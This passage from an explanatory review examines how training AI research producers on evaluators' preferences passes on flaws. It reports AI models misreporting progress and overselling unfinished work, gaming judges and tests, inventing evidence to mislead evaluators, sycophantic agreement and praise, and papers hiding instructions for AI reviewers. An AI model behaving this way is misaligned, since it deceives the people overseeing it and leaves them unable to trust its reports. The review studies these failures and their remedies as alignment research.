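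On requests held back from training, the reward models for the two PhD researchers ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as the researcher 77 and 80 percent of the time, excluding ties. Each model also predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75 percent of the time, so much of what it had learned was not specific to one researcher. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Haiku's own preferences 92 percent of the time, but the two researchers' preferences only 54 and 46 percent of the time. A reward model can therefore be very accurate about its evaluator and still be useless for predicting someone else's preferences.

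In a blind comparison, the PhD researchers then judged ideas from their own producers against ideas from GPT-4.1, an older but much larger model. They preferred their own producer's idea in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 cases. Choosing at random would give a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about one time in thirteen, so this is only weak evidence that the small producers are better.

Training the producer with the reward model worked better than using the reward model only to select ideas. In one test, Gu and colleagues had the untrained producer write eight ideas and used the reward model to pick the best. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose ratings had trained that reward model, still preferred the trained producer's idea in 60 of 76 cases. Part of the improvement came from an ordinary model that took points off during training for problems such as unsupported claims and unrealistic plans. Terra preferred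 the full system to one trained without these quality checks in 69 of 76 cases, and to one trained without the reward model in 51. In the citation experiments, where a 4B judge trained a 30B producer, most of the gain likewise came from training with an ordinary judge.

These producers learned to write ideas that particular researchers like. As with the rubric-trained plans, nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether those researchers chose well.

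### Borrowing the producer's ability

Leike's idea of having a second model point out flaws in code can also help when the judge is a weak model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another copy said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after seeing only the proposer's defense.

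| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the proposer solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in judging score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points |
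| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |

(The judging score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.)

Gemini 3 Flash benefited from the critic even though it could solve only about one puzzle in eight itself. This is evidence against the stronger reading of step 1, at least for work with a right answer. In the three pairs that improved, the judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the work less once it had a critic's opinion to rely on. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

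Debate adds those further rounds. The hope is that a debater defending the truth can lead the judge to the one step where a long argument fails, so the judge doesn't have to check the rest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used an adversarial critic to train a producer. One model learned to solve mathematics problems and to attack its own solutions, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

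The judge could solve only 66.7 percent of the problems itself. When the solver was trained with the judge alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, then fell as it learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers.

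An extra round, in which the solver answered the critic, also helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The extra round then brought accuracy nearly back to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique.

But the critic could also fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long attacks, and it invented quotations from the solver's work when facing the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. They could measure this because the mathematics problems had known answers, and they expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on subjective questions.

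People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half of the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate. It did not improve when people instead questioned a single model that argued for one answer, whether true or false.

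Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues see this as support for human oversight through debate, but even the weighted votes were wrong about a third of the time, on questions that experts could have answered.

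### Splitting the judgment

Another way to help a judge is to divide one hard question into several easier ones. For proposal A, which was to look for traces that jailbreaks leave in a model, one person could search for earlier papers, another could check whether the team could finish in four months, and a third could ask whether existing tools would detect the traces. If a question were still too hard, someone could divide it again. A final judge would then combine the answers.

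The closest recent test with measured results is the rubric study, because a rubric replaces one overall grade with ten smaller ones. Goel and colleagues trained a 4B producer with different versions of the rubric and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the plans. With the full method, the plans met 29.7 percent of the requirements, up from 12.0 percent before training. They met 20.9 percent when the training judge had only the general guidelines, and 19.8 percent when it had only the paper's requirements. This suggests that detailed questions make a judge more useful, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from dividing the judgment and how much from the extra information in the rubric.

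Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. In their example, a judge must decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Methods such as debate generally assume that one person can answer each small question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

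Their other objection is that even correct answers can be hard to recombine. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies each report a favorable result. Each study is twice as likely to do so if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that would make an unsafe system look exactly as good as a safe one, the chance is about 1 in 11. Someone who checked each study separately could find nothing wrong with any of them and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

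Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. Engineers already use diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These may help, but only with connections somebody has noticed. Ordinary research proposals also rest on shared assumptions, though a mistake there usually wastes only money and time.

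### Starting with work that experiments can check

Carlsmith also doubts that splitting up the work and using debate can make just any judge good enough. A large team of people with no training in physics would probably struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the work is divided. His plan is to first automate the testable parts of alignment research, where judges already do fairly well.

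Someone trying to reduce a model's prediction error can check whether it fell. Biologists and physicists also have to answer vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, but further experiments and mathematics have helped them reach agreement. Philosophers and people who forecast the distant future mostly have to think and argue, and their disagreements tend to last.

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles biology or physics in this respect. Once AI systems could do that research, they could run large numbers of experiments on debate and other ways of helping judges. They could also study how models work internally, and how their behavior on tasks people can check carries over to tasks people can't. People could then assess conceptual research, which experiments can't test directly, both by judging the work itself with better help and by judging whether the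 system that produced it was trustworthy.

The plan needs research only as good as that of top human experts, which should be easier to evaluate than superhuman work. It also doesn't need automated researchers to have good taste in every field at once. The agents that Wen and colleagues used to improve weak-to-strong training are an early example of the plan's first stage. But their trouble with Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method that works in a small experiment can fail where people need it.

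Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments may show that even the best ways of helping judges help only a little. Testing those methods on conceptual research is also difficult, because there is often no agreed answer to compare with the judge's. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts help with questions that only experts can judge reliably, then measuring how close their answers come to the experts'. They also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so that the researchers know the results but the model wasn't trained on them. Either test could show that a weaker judge had learned to evaluate work it couldn't have produced. When experts disagree and no result is available, as with how much the answer to proposal A would matter, researchers would have to assume that the same methods still work.

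## Which failures does training on preferences pass on?

Rubrics, critics and smaller questions can make an evaluator's mistakes rarer, but they don't eliminate them. According to step 4 of the argument, a model trained on the evaluator's verdicts inherits the remaining mistakes. How many it inherits depends on what the reward model learns from the verdicts and how strongly developers then optimize the producer for high scores.

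### From a slight bias to a habit

The Bradley–Terry model is the formula that turns evaluators' choices into scores. The gap between two outputs' scores is the logarithm of the odds that evaluators prefer one to the other. Anything that makes evaluators more likely to choose an output therefore raises its score, whether or not it makes the work better. According to Nathan Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the influences combined in this single score include helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

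Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often give verdicts without holding a view, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100, which would be surprising if the inconsistency were only random noise.

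Training can turn a slight bias into a strong habit. *PARROT* (2025), a test of how easily models give in to pressure, cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues, based on about 15,000 comparisons, that an answer was about 6 percent more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs. Suppose this means evaluators choose an agreeing answer over an equally good correction 56 percent of the time. The formula then gives the agreeing answer a lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24.

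Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what optimization does with such a lead. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developers push. If a model agreed with the user half of the time before training, a lead of 0.24 would have these effects:

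| Strength of optimization (β) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 92% |

The model ends up agreeing almost every time, although no evaluator cared much about agreement.

Training doesn't always strengthen a bias that appears in most comparisons, though. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect of gentle training depends on the average log-odds of the evaluators' choices, so a few strong rejections can outweigh many slight preferences. For example, evaluators might choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds would then be −0.28, and gentle training would make the model agree less.

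One experiment tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. Each prompt combined a factual question with a mistaken belief held by the user, and the reward models scored 64 generated answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Preference-based training can therefore either correct a fault or pass it on, depending on what evaluators reward in that kind of case.

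### The overoptimization curve

Reward models also make mistakes that their evaluators would not make. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimize against them. Human verdicts were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human evaluators. The researchers used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train other, mostly much smaller, reward models. As they optimized a producer against one of these new models, the new model's score kept rising, but the original model's score rose and then fell.

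They plotted this against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the producer's outputs have moved from where they started. When the producer writes *n* answers and the copy picks the best, the gain in true score follows:

gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*), with *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula becomes *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*). Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25. Choosing the best of 16 answers gains 0.90 standard deviations, and the gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, it falls to 0.66. A developer who watched only the copy's score would think the extra answers had helped.

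Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger producer did not make it noticeably worse.

Some newer methods train the producer directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize, and that correcting for length does not eliminate the problem.

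Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the evaluator and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only 41 percent. The distance a producer can safely move, measured by KL divergence, also grows only with the logarithm, so collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make strong optimization safe.

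All these experiments with a model as the evaluator treat that model's verdict as correct by definition. They measure how badly a reward model copies its evaluator but not, as Gao and colleagues point out, the evaluator's own mistakes. Measuring those mistakes requires either human evaluators or tasks with known answers.

### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is one mistake that evaluators themselves make. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had said yes in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 percent of them.

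Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. People rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. If a developer used those quality ratings as a reward, training would favor sycophantic answers.

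In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize research on sycophancy for not testing how people perceive it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments partly do, but most measurements still depend on a researcher's definition of what counts as sycophantic.

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much praise a contribution deserved, given its quality and what one would expect of the person, and counted anything beyond that as excessive. GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 15.1 percent of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3 percent. The rates varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 0.3 percent in chemistry and 1.3 percent in economics, where the answers could be checked, but 41.9 percent in moral reasoning.

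Some of the contributions were meaningless sentences that sounded deep. When a user described as a teacher offered "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the tension between two of the sentence's words "genuinely interesting". A model that responds this way to a vague research idea is no help to the person who had it, and would be a poor judge to train on.

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two experienced schoolteachers to label excessive praise, and the teachers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58). The exact rates therefore depend on what counts as excessive, though a different standard would hardly explain the gap between chemistry and moral reasoning. The study also doesn't establish that preference-based training caused the praise, since models could have learned some of it from human writing.

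Shapira and colleagues suggest why sycophancy might be worse in research than in ordinary labeling. They conjecture that evaluators favor agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because an answer that agrees with the user then also agrees with the judge. Nobody has tested this, but it would apply to a research leader who asks for proposals on their own agenda and then grades them.

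### Convincing people of wrong answers

Evaluators can also approve of work because they can't see what is wrong with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems, all with known answers. The researchers trained small models with ordinary RLHF methods. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

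| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

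The models' true accuracy barely changed. Each question had two possible answers, so an evaluator guessing at random would have been wrong half the time, but after the first kind of training, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually look for. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests.

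Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. The harm therefore came mostly from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But the TASTE researchers had only six minutes to score each proposal alone, and they had no answer key to check whether a proposal had misled them.

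Developers sometimes deliberately train models to persuade, for example to negotiate. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what else such a model learns. A small model played the prosecutor in historical London trials and presented evidence from a fixed list to a juror, played by another model. The only substantial reward was for how far the juror moved towards conviction.

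With a juror who began at a 10 percent chance of convicting, 100 steps of training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained prosecutor also invented more claims in new settings, such as persuading someone to view a house.

Wei and colleagues found that logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish logical argument from fabrication, so the prosecutor could learn both. Training also made the prosecutor worse at recognizing its own fabrications as false, so some of them were probably mistakes rather than deliberate deception.

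Teaching the model to detect fabrication did not reliably make it more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest demonstrations and penalties for misleading ones worked better. Those penalties depended on checking claims against a fixed list of evidence, which someone judging the predictions in a proposal for new research doesn't have.

### Reports that look like success

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, described how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved when he gave them large, difficult projects and let them run unsupervised for long periods. They oversold their work and often stopped early. It seemed to him that a lot was getting done, and he found out only later how little they had accomplished.

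In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

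Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the write-ups often misled reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers' assessments could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated looked better despite accomplishing less. If a developer had used those reviews as a reward, training would have favored cheating.

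This is one researcher's experience with two models that newer ones have since replaced. Greenblatt says that his unusual tasks probably made the problems more common, and that he can't always tell dishonest behavior from a lack of ability. He gave a 70 percent chance that the problems would greatly decrease within a year on the kind of work he was giving the models, and about a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. He did not expect the same for work that is very hard to check.

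Model judges have failed in similar ways in controlled experiments. Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics solver that learned to fool its judge. Goel and colleagues trained a planning model with a rubric, and eventually its scores rose only with the judge that applied the rubric. A rubric limits what a judge looks for, but the judge still has to decide whether, for example, a sentence about controlling costs amounts to a workable budget.

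Human authors also have a reason to please automated reviewers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, by authors at 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be favorable. Conferences can search for hidden text, but they can do less about authors who revise a paper repeatedly and submit the version a model scores highest. Such authors break no obvious rule, but they are choosing the best of *n* drafts by an imperfect score, and as *n* grows, the true quality of the chosen draft may eventually fall.

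### What this would do to research taste

No published experiment has trained a producer on researchers' verdicts and then carried out its proposals to see how its taste had changed. Evidence from other tasks suggests three problems to look for.

A producer could learn to write ideas that sound new. Reviewers rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas as more novel than human ideas until they saw the results. Experts who searched for sources found copied methods that might otherwise have passed as original. A reviewer without time to search will tend to reward an unfamiliar description. If renaming an old method raises the producer's score, training will make the producer do it more often.

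A model trained on preferences could also learn to write plans that seem sound whether or not they are. The experts in the rubric study preferred the trained model's plans overall, but not on feasibility. A model can make a plan look careful by listing risks and setting out a timetable, without identifying which risk is likely to stop the project.

The third problem is a drift towards what evaluators already like. Suppose they choose the more familiar of two equally good proposals 56 percent of the time. This gives familiar proposals the same lead as the bias for agreement gave agreeable ones, so a producer that began with half of its proposals on familiar topics could end with 92 percent, even though no individual choice was a mistake. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators of medical proposals marked down the most novel fifth, so the bias is plausible, but the size used here is only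 an illustration.

The drift could also be hard to notice. An evaluator who keeps seeing good proposals on familiar topics has little reason to ask what is missing. If many laboratories used the same producer, later evaluators would also have read more of the kind of work it favors.

### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval changes which errors remain. Suppose a producer makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can recognize 80. If training removes everything reviewers object to, the work improves, but reviewers can't see any of the 20 errors that are left. A clean review was evidence that the work was right before training, because reviewers would have caught most errors, but afterwards the work gets a clean review whether or not it is right.

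The programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues changed in roughly this way. They contained fewer of the errors that people check for, but evaluators approved more wrong programs. Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how much this happens in alignment research. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger for AI systems because developers optimize them for approval much more heavily.

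They give further reasons to expect hidden errors. A model may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test for deceptive behavior a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. AI systems can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Later, some of the systems' arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

Having many reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all miss the same errors. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. Human reviewers have common blind spots too, but AI systems vary less, since even different models share biases if developers trained them against the same reward model. A shared bias could let an error appear in hundreds of papers, pass every review, and look better supported with each new paper that repeats it.

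It would also be hard to separate out the doubtful judgments so that people check only those. An AI system that writes code for an experiment decides what to measure, which results to plot and which odd results to mention. These decisions require taste, even though the task as a whole seems well defined.

### Are these failures special to preferences?

Models can also game scores based on outcomes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. Models also cheated in the automated research experiments by Si and colleagues. Rewards from real experiments narrowed the range of those models' ideas too, so training can reduce variety even when it doesn't use an evaluator's preferences.

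The programming result from Wen and colleagues also belongs partly on this side. The reward came from a program that ran two simple tests. The researchers chose it because its verdicts resembled those of human evaluators, who also wrote a few simple tests. The program and the hurried evaluators missed much the same errors, and a model trained on the program's verdicts learned to get past the evaluators too.

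Gaming is therefore a general result of optimizing an imperfect score. Training on preferences changes which errors the score contains and how easily someone can correct them. Flattery has no effect on a unit test, and if a program passes a test without doing its job, the developer can write a better test that other programmers will usually agree is better. Shapira and colleagues similarly regard a bias in a verifiable reward as a mistake in specifying the task, whereas a reward model that favors agreement may accurately reflect what evaluators preferred. In that case, collecting more of the same verdicts would only record the preference more precisely.

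Training on preferences can also make the problem harder for people to notice. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after the model was trained this way. Developers often check a model by reading some of its outputs, and the arguments that misled the evaluators could mislead them too.

The producer inherits sycophancy from the evaluator, whose preference reaches it through the reward model. Optimization can then amplify that preference, so that a behavior preferred 56 percent of the time appears 92 percent of the time. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured were not inherited, because the evaluator would have rejected the work. They began with errors in the reward model's copy of the evaluator's preferences. Sycophancy is also not always rewarded. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models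 favored the correction over the user's mistake.

### How much developers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to use several judges, but this works only as far as they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* judges leaves this share of the original error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

If judges' errors are independent, averaging sixteen judges leaves about 6 percent of a single judge's error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, sixteen judges leave 34 percent, and even a million would leave 30. The same limit applies to reward models. According to the title of a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Errors should be less correlated among judges from different companies, fields and schools of thought than among copies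 of one model, though nobody has measured the correlation between such judges for research taste.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the least consistent judges can change the majority's verdict as well as make it steadier. A developer who drops them should check which opinions this removes.

Discussion helps with mistakes that someone in the group can explain, such as the misreadings that caused some disagreements in TASTE. But discussing proposals increased agreement within grant panels and not between them, so developers should keep some groups apart and compare their conclusions. Debate and critique can give judges information they lack, provided the critic doesn't mislead them. Bowkis and colleagues also mention training judges, having the producer point out its most important decisions, and asking experts to revise their answers over several structured rounds. They expect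 all these methods to fall short on the hardest tasks because human judgment is limited.

Developers can also keep some experts' verdicts out of training. If the reward model's scores keep rising after these held-out experts' scores stop rising, the producer has started to exploit the reward model. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model for this check and kept a fairly early version of their planner. The check becomes less useful if developers repeatedly use the same experts to choose between versions, because they then select for those experts' mistakes too. It also can't detect an error that the held-out experts share with everyone else.

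Collecting new verdicts during training allows more optimization before quality falls. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the added gain is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to four adds twice as much as going from one to two. This assumes that the formula's constants stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues had not tested. New verdicts correct only the reward model's errors about what the evaluator prefers, so if the evaluator likes flattery, the new verdicts will still favor it.

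Stopping optimization early limits every kind of failure, but it also gives up some improvement. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty for moving too far from the original model had about the same effect. Neither method removes a bias that favors agreement from the start, since even gentle optimization makes the model agree a little more. To prevent that increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. To apply it, the developer has to detect agreement reliably and know that the belief is false. With a research proposal, the developer usually doesn't know which of the evaluators' beliefs are false.

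None of these measures would remove a bias that all the available experts share. Developers could look for one by carrying out some of the proposals that evaluators rejected, picked at random, and comparing the results with those of the proposals they chose. For projects like the ones in TASTE, each test would take four months and cost up to $60,000 in computing.
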